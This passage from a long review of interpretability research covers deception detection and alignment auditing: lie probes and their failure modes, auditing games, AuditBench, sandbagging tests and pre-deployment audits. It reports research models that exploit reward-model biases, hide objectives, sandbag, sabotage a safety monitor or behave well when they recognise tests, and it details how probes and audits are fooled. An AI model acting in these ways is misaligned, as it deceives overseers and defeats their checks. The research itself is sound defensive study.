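Suppose a user asks a model how to make a virus more dangerous, and the model replies "I do not know the answer." Suppose also that it picks the right option when the same question appears in an ordinary exam. The reply has several possible explanations:

- It may be a false statement and nothing more. Models sometimes deny abilities that they plainly have in other settings, perhaps without registering that the denial is wrong.
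- It may be an instructed lie. The prompt told the model to play someone who knows no biology, and it complied.
- It may be strategic deception. The model has inferred that its developers are testing it for dangerous knowledge, and it hides what it knows so that they will release it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to make someone else believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They contrast it with an opossum playing dead, which fools predators by reflex. To tell strategic deception from reflex, an experimenter has to change what the deceiver believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

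In name copying, the prompt determines the correct answer. For deception, the experimenter has no known correct label to test against, because the question and reply together don't establish which explanation of the reply is right. Matched prompts are also hard to construct because nobody can set a model's intent directly. Researchers can vary an instruction, a role or an incentive, but each of these changes much else in the activations.

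### Patching an instructed lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, avoided this difficulty by studying only lies they had instructed the model to tell. They gave Llama-2-70b-chat simple true and false statements, with a system prompt telling it to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with high confidence, so ignorance was unlikely to explain wrong answers. With the best lying prompts, the larger model was often right less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used information about the right answer to give the wrong one.

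The researchers started the model's reply with a phrase like "The statement is definitely" so that the answer would be one token, which gave them most of the conveniences of a toy task. They then copied, or patched, the outputs of attention heads from honest runs into lying runs over the last 25 tokens. Patching all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out one head at a time and found that omitting any of 46 heads (0.9% of the total) lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science facts. Because the search used only 50 statements, one changed answer moved accuracy by two points, and some of the 46 heads may have been selected by chance.

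Patching the same heads worked unevenly on other subjects. Accuracy after patching was 72% for statements about companies and 69% for cities, but 46% for chemical elements and 40% for inventions. The honest model's accuracy on the elements was only 65%. With one differently worded lying prompt, the patched model was at least as accurate as the honest one on some subjects.

Campbell and colleagues also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in the honest runs and applied them to the lying runs. In the early and middle layers, some of these probes were about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, some falling to 10%, as if the model had first computed the correct answer and then reversed it. This plausibly explains how the model follows an instruction to give wrong answers, but it needn't involve deceit. One of the prompts they class as lying merely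 asks the model to be competent and to swap the words "True" and "False".

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for attention heads shared by sycophancy and lying in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between contrasting prompts, such as a false statement and a true one, and compared the top of each list. The median overlap was 67%, whereas chance would produce about one shared head. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, and path patching 275 connections had almost identical effects on the two tasks (a correlation of 0.993). Setting the shared heads to zero raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these models register the user's error and agree anyway.

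This is much better evidence about sycophancy than about deception. The main "lying" task only uses true and false statements, without anyone lying, and Pandey says that the word refers to an internal signal and implies nothing about knowing or intent. When Pandey instructed seven of the models to lie, between 25% and 74% of the top heads were also top heads for sycophancy. Zeroing the heads left factual judgement intact, which counts somewhat against the idea that they detect falsehood. They seem to matter more for acting on that judgement when a user pushes for the opposite answer. At 70 billion parameters, patching the heads was sufficient to restore the behaviour, but the heads were no longer necessary for it. Arditi and Obeso had found the same for refusal.

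### Training a probe on orders to deceive

Most researchers who want to detect deception have skipped the circuit and trained a probe. A linear probe turns an activation with the numbers *a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ into a score:

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + ... + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones low. The weights define a direction in activation space, so scoring each token takes one dot product. To judge a whole reply, researchers usually average its token scores and flag the reply if the average exceeds a threshold.

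Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three others published the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. One of them was Stefan Heimersheim, co-author of the guide to activation patching. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take a simple factual claim, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Run it once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
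3. Save the activations at each token of the reply except the last five. The probe then sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the claim true or false.
4. Train the probe to tell which prompt came before the claim.

This is a matched pair in the style of the toy tasks. The two sides have the same words but different instructions, which stand in for intent.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest replies higher. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe scored above 0.96 in settings such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. In the insider trading setting, a model playing a trading bot acts on an illegal tip and then has to answer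 its manager's questions about the trade. The probe, trained on whales and similar topics, had apparently learned something that carried over to a quite different kind of lie.

The probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper had described. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

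The probe also raised false alarms on fiction and role-play. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company. The model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes built in different ways. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Across ten test sets in Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. They advise organisations to match the probe to the kind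 of deception they fear. This advice helps only organisations that know what kind to expect. Even in artificial tests where the kind was known, the matching probe ranked among the top three of 16 in just half the cases.

Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears, and in 2024 another Anthropic team reported that simple probes could detect them. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only executing a conditioned reflex, and they read the 2024 work as suggesting the latter. Training a model to misbehave on one consistent cue may also give it an unusually clear internal representation of that cue. A probe that detects this representation may be of little use on a model that learned to deceive without such a consistent cue.

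### What the probes respond to

In late 2025, Kretschmar and others released Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that four open models generated themselves. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard probes performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary answers.

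The hardest dataset contains the virus example, in which a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916.

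Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. To find a direction for knowledge, they had Claude Opus write 60 questions that the tested model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then inserted the same denials as the tested model's replies to both sets. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest replies in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. This comparison controlled for the wording of the replies, but the questions still differed in topic. The direction also tracks whether the model has the answer, so it would not distinguish lying from playing ignorant on request.

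In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the false cues directly. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half from ordinary assistants and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

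The team then built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", obeys it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will classify the wrong answer as honest. In the second test, the true answer is less probable than the false one, and in the third, it contradicts the beliefs of the character the model is playing. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three. Olah had warned that a probe finds whatever correlates with its label, and these experiments identify some of the correlates.

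They also point to a remedy, since a new probe trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions passed all three. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, likewise blames narrow training data. Probes for the Gemma 3 models recovered to an average AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles once the training examples varied in style. Both results are encouraging, but researchers can vary only the cues they think of, and a new kind of lie may come with different cues.

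### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

A sparse autoencoder might solve this problem by letting a person inspect a handful of labelled features and discard the irrelevant ones. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the idea on a related task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Plain linear probes did very well, even on kinds of request missing from the training data. Probes restricted to a few sparse-autoencoder features could match them on familiar requests but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. This result was one reason the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

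*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that using features labelled as deceptive failed to prevent strategic lying in a game, although some patterns in the features separated replies to insider-trading prompts. The paper leaves open whether the automatic labels were poor or strategic lying is spread over too many features.

The 2026 results do not overturn DeepMind's finding, but they make the plain probes' advantage look smaller. Harmful intent is visible in the text of a request, and people can mostly agree on how to label it. But when used to detect lies, the plain probes depended on obedience and wording.

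### Whether anyone can label the test cases

Chughtai helped build the 2025 probe, and later that year he, Smith and Nanda argued that nobody could yet say how well such a probe works. Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. The three researchers think the field lacks convincing examples of strategic deception, the kind that worries people most.

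Role-play is one reason it is hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In a widely used honesty test, a model plays a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but surrounded the lie with stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. It seemed to be writing fiction, and writing a character who lies doesn't deceive the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

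A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. After the honesty test's scenarios, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, saying so was not a lie, but a researcher comparing its answers across the two contexts would have labelled it as one.

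A less ambitious approach is to detect statements that contradict the model's usual beliefs, whatever the motive. Liars' Bench does roughly this, as do von Klinski and colleagues, who count a character's falsehoods as lies because users see the same misinformation either way. This makes labelling easier, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers still have to establish what the model believes in the given situation. For example, a trigger planted by training might change which answer the model believes is right.

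Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues did this with 13 model organisms trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They kept only replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested some of the models on new tasks to check that the belief had spread beyond the training examples. They then compared detectors on these models and on models only prompted to lie. Besides the 2025 probe, they tried another that reads the model's activations when it answers "did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

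| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies / trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies / trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

The probes' AUROC fell less than their balanced accuracy, so they kept some ability to rank lies above honest replies even where the threshold no longer worked. Training was not the only cause of the drop, since the 2025 probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues only prompted models to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 in that test. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected those lies because they could be identified this way.

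Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires having already detected the lie by another method. This leaves out lies that no method can yet detect. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem with labels based on a model's written reasoning, where any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention is labelled honest. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. They still think a detector could help in a wider investigation, even if it reacts only to something that tends to accompany lying.

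Detectors may also generalise from easy lies to serious ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule that out, but they say it would require an internal mechanism that is active whenever a model deceives, and they don't assume that one exists. A chess program can play the same tactic repeatedly without representing it, because it runs a new search for each move. A probe's score on one set of lies can't show whether deception has a shared mechanism, but tracing several kinds of lie and comparing the components they use could. Pandey's finding of overlapping heads is a start, although Pandey traced only lies that the models had been instructed to tell.

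## Auditing models for hidden objectives

Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief, so they knew which belief to look for in the models' reasoning. In the toy tasks and the work on refusal and sycophancy, researchers chose a behaviour and then asked what produced it. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden objective must first work out which behaviour needs explaining, and each example of it may look harmless. A recipe that contains chocolate may not seem suspicious until someone asks what it has in common with the same model's other habits, such as writing numbers with needless decimal places, recommending films nobody asked about and urging people to vote.

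Before using activation patching, an investigator needs a hypothesis about which behaviour to compare. Researchers call the search for that hypothesis alignment auditing. They test their methods in auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The researchers who planted the flaw know what it is, so they can check the other group's answer, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

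### A model trained to exploit its graders

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic, where Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025. The objective they planted concerns reward models. When developers fine-tune a model on human preferences, people can't rate every reply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores in training. A reward model can be biased, giving high scores to things people don't want. The researchers set out to build a model that pursued high scores by exploiting these biases, even at the user's expense.

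According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish, and for Python variable names in a style Python programmers normally avoid. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said the work took several months and required new techniques.

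Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B:

1. The model trains on synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe the biases as facts about reward models. At this point it has only read about them.
2. It trains on replies that exploit the biases. The Anthropic team used imitation followed by reinforcement learning. The replication used pairs of replies, one that exploited more biases and one that exploited fewer, and trained the model to prefer the first.
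3. It trains against attempts to make it confess. A second model invents ways to extract the secret, and the target learns to prefer replies that conceal it.

Both teams kept five of the biases out of the second stage. The replicated model had been trained on descriptions of these five but never on exploiting them, and it exploited them anyway. A model that had learned only a list of separate habits would not be expected to do this, which supports describing what it learned as an objective. This generalisation depended on the training method, since a version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies did not show it.

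### What the four teams found

Four teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model through an API and failed despite what VentureBeat calls extensive efforts.

Some of the teams also had a sparse autoencoder, and Neel Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one of these teams won. Its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well. New York is three hours ahead, so the fastest solution probably took about a morning. That speed is impressive, but it may reflect one person's skill or luck as much as the autoencoder.

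Three kinds of evidence pointed to the objective. The first came from user persona sampling, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to hide the objective only when speaking as the assistant, and Marks said that its simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that only 1.2% of samples in the original study revealed information about the biases. The figure was 11.4% for a related method, in which the model continues a third-person description of the assistant's strange behaviour. At the 1.2% rate, 200 independent samples would include at least one revealing message about 91% of the time, but the investigator would still have to notice it.

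The other two kinds were internal features and training data. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active when the model exploited a bias, even in reply to innocent questions. According to a United Nations University article, these methods helped auditors connect the odd replies to particular training documents about reward-model biases.

The replication shows in more detail how an investigator could get from a feature to the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues recorded how active each feature was at the token that introduces the assistant's reply, added this up over many prompts, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active on the words where the model applied a bias, such as a country's population in brackets, an unnecessary decimal point or a film recommendation. These habits have nothing obvious in common, so a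 shared feature suggests a shared cause. The feature was also active in the synthetic documents, on descriptions of the biases and mentions of a supposed Oxford study of them. An investigator with access to those documents could then read what the habits were for.

The feature would have been much harder to interpret without the documents. In the original Llama model, it is active mostly on chemistry and other technical text, but also on text about machine learning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew the objective when they found the feature, and say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team that didn't know it.

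None of this evidence involved a circuit. The auditors had to identify the model's objective, which auditors can do from a feature or a document without tracing how the model computes its replies. Anthropic's researchers mapped part of the mechanism in an attribution graph, but they already knew the objective.

### Whether the training data gave the answer away

The team that failed lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two the others needed. The data alone might have been enough, since it included documents that explicitly described the biases. Anthropic had also trained its sparse autoencoder on those documents. Autoencoders learn features for whatever is common in their training data, so this one was more likely than usual to have a clear feature for reward-model biases.

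Developers have their own training data and arguably should use it in an audit, but nobody will have written documents describing a flaw that arose by accident. If a model learned to exploit its reward model during ordinary training, the data might contain thousands of replies that were rewarded for the wrong reasons and no text identifying them. A search would at best find examples, and someone would still have to notice the pattern.

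Removing the tools one at a time gives better evidence, but this is impractical with people because nobody can play the same game twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaces the human teams with a language model that can chat with the target, search the target's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. This agent solved the original game 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

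Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. If the data alone had given the answer away, the interpretability tools should have mattered little. The data therefore explains part of the teams' success, but probably not all of it. The result applies only loosely to people, who don't lose track of a long investigation the way these agents sometimes did. The researchers also developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, which may have inflated its success rate.

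In one published example, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it by talking to the model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of writing programs that pass particular tests without solving the problem. Some, such as constant flattery and a tone that grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are closer to quirks than objectives.

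The researchers trained each behaviour into some models using conversations that demonstrated it, and into others using 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that taught it only what to say or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, so each success rate comes from 896 attempts. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and the table shows the results of adding one more tool.

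| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester of model behaviour | 30.9% |
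| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural, and none outperformed ordinary chat until a helper model generated varied prompts for it. Without the helper, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent could set the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

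Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also tested five internal tools: two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much these tools helped depended on how the target had acquired its behaviour and learned to hide it. The next table gives their average effect on the agent's success rate, in percentage points compared with ordinary chat.

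| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations demonstrating it | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The top-left figure understates the better internal tools because it includes steering towards honesty, which scored about 11 points below ordinary chat on those models. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%, compared with 40.2% for chat. Raw text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models, and still reached 82.6% after the stronger training against confessing, which had made the internal tools counterproductive on average. Its advantage on these models makes sense, because a model that learned from documents is likely to reproduce them when it continues raw text.

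No tool helped much with models that had learned from demonstrations and undergone the stronger training. The best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat. These models may be the more realistic targets, because they had not been trained on documents describing the flaw and so could not repeat them.

Reading activations can help by suggesting topics for the agent to ask about. For example, one group of models expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with the milder concealment, the agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed that features for AI governance and criticism of government were active on general questions about the model, so the agent asked about AI policy and compared the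 answers with those on other kinds of regulation. The agent found the bias in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools that had a helper.

Another group of models gave nothing but praise to researchers who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped with these, probably because the agent read activations on general prompts that didn't mention Anthropic, so whatever drives the behaviour may not have been active. User persona sampling with a helper did much better. The models wrote messages from invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An internal tool can reveal only what is happening on the prompts the investigator tries, so the investigator still has to find the right prompt.

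Another obstacle is that an agent can fail to draw the right conclusion even when a tool produces the right evidence, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. For models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread behavioural evidence, mistaking the escalating enthusiasm described in Petri's summaries for sycophancy.

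Studies that score a tool by itself can show that the evidence is available, but *AuditBench* found that this isn't enough for an investigator to succeed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues mention one such study, in which Cywiński and others (2025) compared behavioural and internal methods for extracting secret knowledge. It used fixed tests, without an investigator who has to decide what to try next. A more capable agent than Haiku might close some of the gap between having the evidence and using it, but it isn't clear whether that would favour internal or behavioural tools.

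### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

Internal tools did best on models trained on documents, plausibly because this training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and others, 2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, a language-model agent given these differences could infer the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Simple interpretability techniques also recovered some of the training material from models trained on synthetic documents.

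A model trained on thousands of texts about one subject may come to represent that subject even when a prompt has nothing to do with it. Hidden objectives are hard to find because an investigator doesn't know which behaviour to look for, but if the model represents the subject this widely, the investigator can find it without knowing the behaviour. The feature that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found in their replication fits this account, as do the AI-governance features that helped the agent.

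Developers can use such comparisons outside games. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning and picked out the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. The team was studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The comparison needs a copy of the model from before the problem appeared. Developers normally have one, but they may not if the flaw developed gradually throughout training.

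The traces help anyone who wants to examine a particular fine-tuning, but they complicate auditing games, because an internal tool may succeed by detecting that the model was recently trained on a narrow subject. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that the same tool would find an objective that developed during ordinary training.

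### Models that hide what they can do

In these games, the investigators knew that something was wrong with every model. In a real audit, there may be nothing wrong, so false alarms matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute made false alarms possible in a game about sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to decide which were underperforming.

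The red team trained two of the five models to sandbag, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The referee could then confirm the hidden ability by supplying the password. The sandbagging models learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

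In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, the same number as if it had called every model a sandbagger.

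The probes did better than the behavioural methods. On one sandbagger, they correctly indicated deception across many tests, whereas prompting and transcripts had misled the team. But the double negatives also triggered them, much as role-play triggered the deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues studied. The blue team had to support its accusations with evidence that the referee could follow, and it found the probes' scores difficult to explain or check. When the behavioural and internal evidence conflicted, it relied too much on the behavioural evidence.

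Training was the most effective method. After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, every sandbagger performed at its full ability. The training also sometimes improved the benign models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate measure of ability may not need to know whether it was, because the training removes any underperformance. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging that depends on a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that serves the model's own goals.

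The researchers tried sparse autoencoders and purpose-built sandbagging probes only after the game, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. These methods showed some promise, but the researchers found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. With one blue team and so few models, the game is too small to give reliable error rates for any method. It shows that a determined opponent can mislead a probe without knowing exactly how it works, by giving unusual habits to models that aren't sandbagging.

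### Audits of deployed models

Anthropic has used auditing agents on its commercial models since Claude Opus 4 in 2025. One agent holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, and some of its findings appeared in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's report on the models' abilities and safety tests. In a test on models with planted flaws, this agent found 7 out of 10 flaws without tools for inspecting the models' internals, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

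In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two benign versions. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied its lists of warning signs to look for. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across the models. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then identified all five correctly within two hours.

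The audit relied entirely on the models' behaviour. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the incriminating transcripts for the other two went unnoticed among thousands. Bowman found those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a "hidden goal". Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model that recognised an audit could behave well until it was over.

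Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to Google DeepMind. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of prompts, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

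The 8% is hard to interpret. The steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness, so the rate could be higher in a model with no suspicion at all. But steering may also cause misbehaviour by disturbing the model in some other way. The DeepMind team says a core difficulty is verifying that such a change comes from evaluation awareness and not from a side effect. In *AuditBench*, for example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Adding random vectors of the same size is a useful check, because an increase that appears only with the chosen vector is harder to attribute to general damage.

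Even so, the internal method did something that behavioural tests couldn't easily do. The obvious alternative is to write tests so realistic that the model can't recognise them as tests, which the DeepMind team expects to be very difficult in the long run. The researchers didn't need a circuit or a detailed account of how the model recognises tests. One pair of prompts was enough because they began with a specific suspicion, and an investigator looking for an unknown objective couldn't have written that pair.

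By 2026, Anthropic's researchers often used sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and similar tools for the case studies in system cards. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) quote resulting claims such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They ask how much such tools add to what a careful reader could learn from the transcript. Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles, so he was partly testing his own method.

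The study used unplanned behaviours that turned up in ordinary transcripts. For example, a Gemma model made a programming error, apparently because the names of a function's parameters misled it. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An automated system ran thousands of such investigations, each with 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred over 30 replies. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and one proposed change, and asked it to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also query the target model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. The last two describe activations in words.

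None of the three tools improved the predictions, although the researchers had picked them because they had helped in earlier auditing games. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools sometimes gave useful hints, but just as often they missed what was important or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might explain it, but both were normally visible in the transcript already, and the output hardly ever identified the feature as the cause.

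The contrast with the auditing games fits the idea that narrow fine-tuning makes a model unusually easy to interpret, but the tasks also differ. In a game, the investigator has to identify an unknown behaviour, and a tool can help just by pointing to a relevant topic. Here, the predictor already knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. The behaviours were also mostly simple, whereas system cards tend to cover more elaborate conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations.

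Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that nothing else can. Many claims in system cards are about what a model believed, which their test doesn't measure directly, but such claims often imply something about causes. For example, the claim that a model considered a bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back, and an activation reading alone can't establish that. They recommend testing such claims where possible by changing the prompt or the activations, although a clean test is often hard to design.

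The researchers also note that most case studies in the system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could conclude from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the internal evidence added. They suggest that future investigations separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the tools revealed. They would treat causal claims based on the tools as suggestive until the tools do better on tests with checkable answers.

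## Attribution graphs applied to arithmetic, refusal and a hidden goal

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested describe what a model's activations contain, but people still have to guess which parts produced the reply. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model produces its reply. The method builds an attribution graph, which maps how interpretable features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and to the model whose hidden objective the auditing teams had looked for.

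Researchers had mostly studied refusal, sycophancy and deception with different tools, which makes the results hard to compare. One group applied the same method, attribution graphs, to addition, refusal and a planted objective.

### How to build a graph

Since most neurons respond to many unrelated things, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, and only a few are active at any token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. If **a**₁, **a**₂ and so on are the feature activations at each layer, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *n* is

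**ŷ**ₙ = *W*₁,ₙ**a**₁ + *W*₂,ₙ**a**₂ + ... + *W*ₙ,ₙ**a**ₙ

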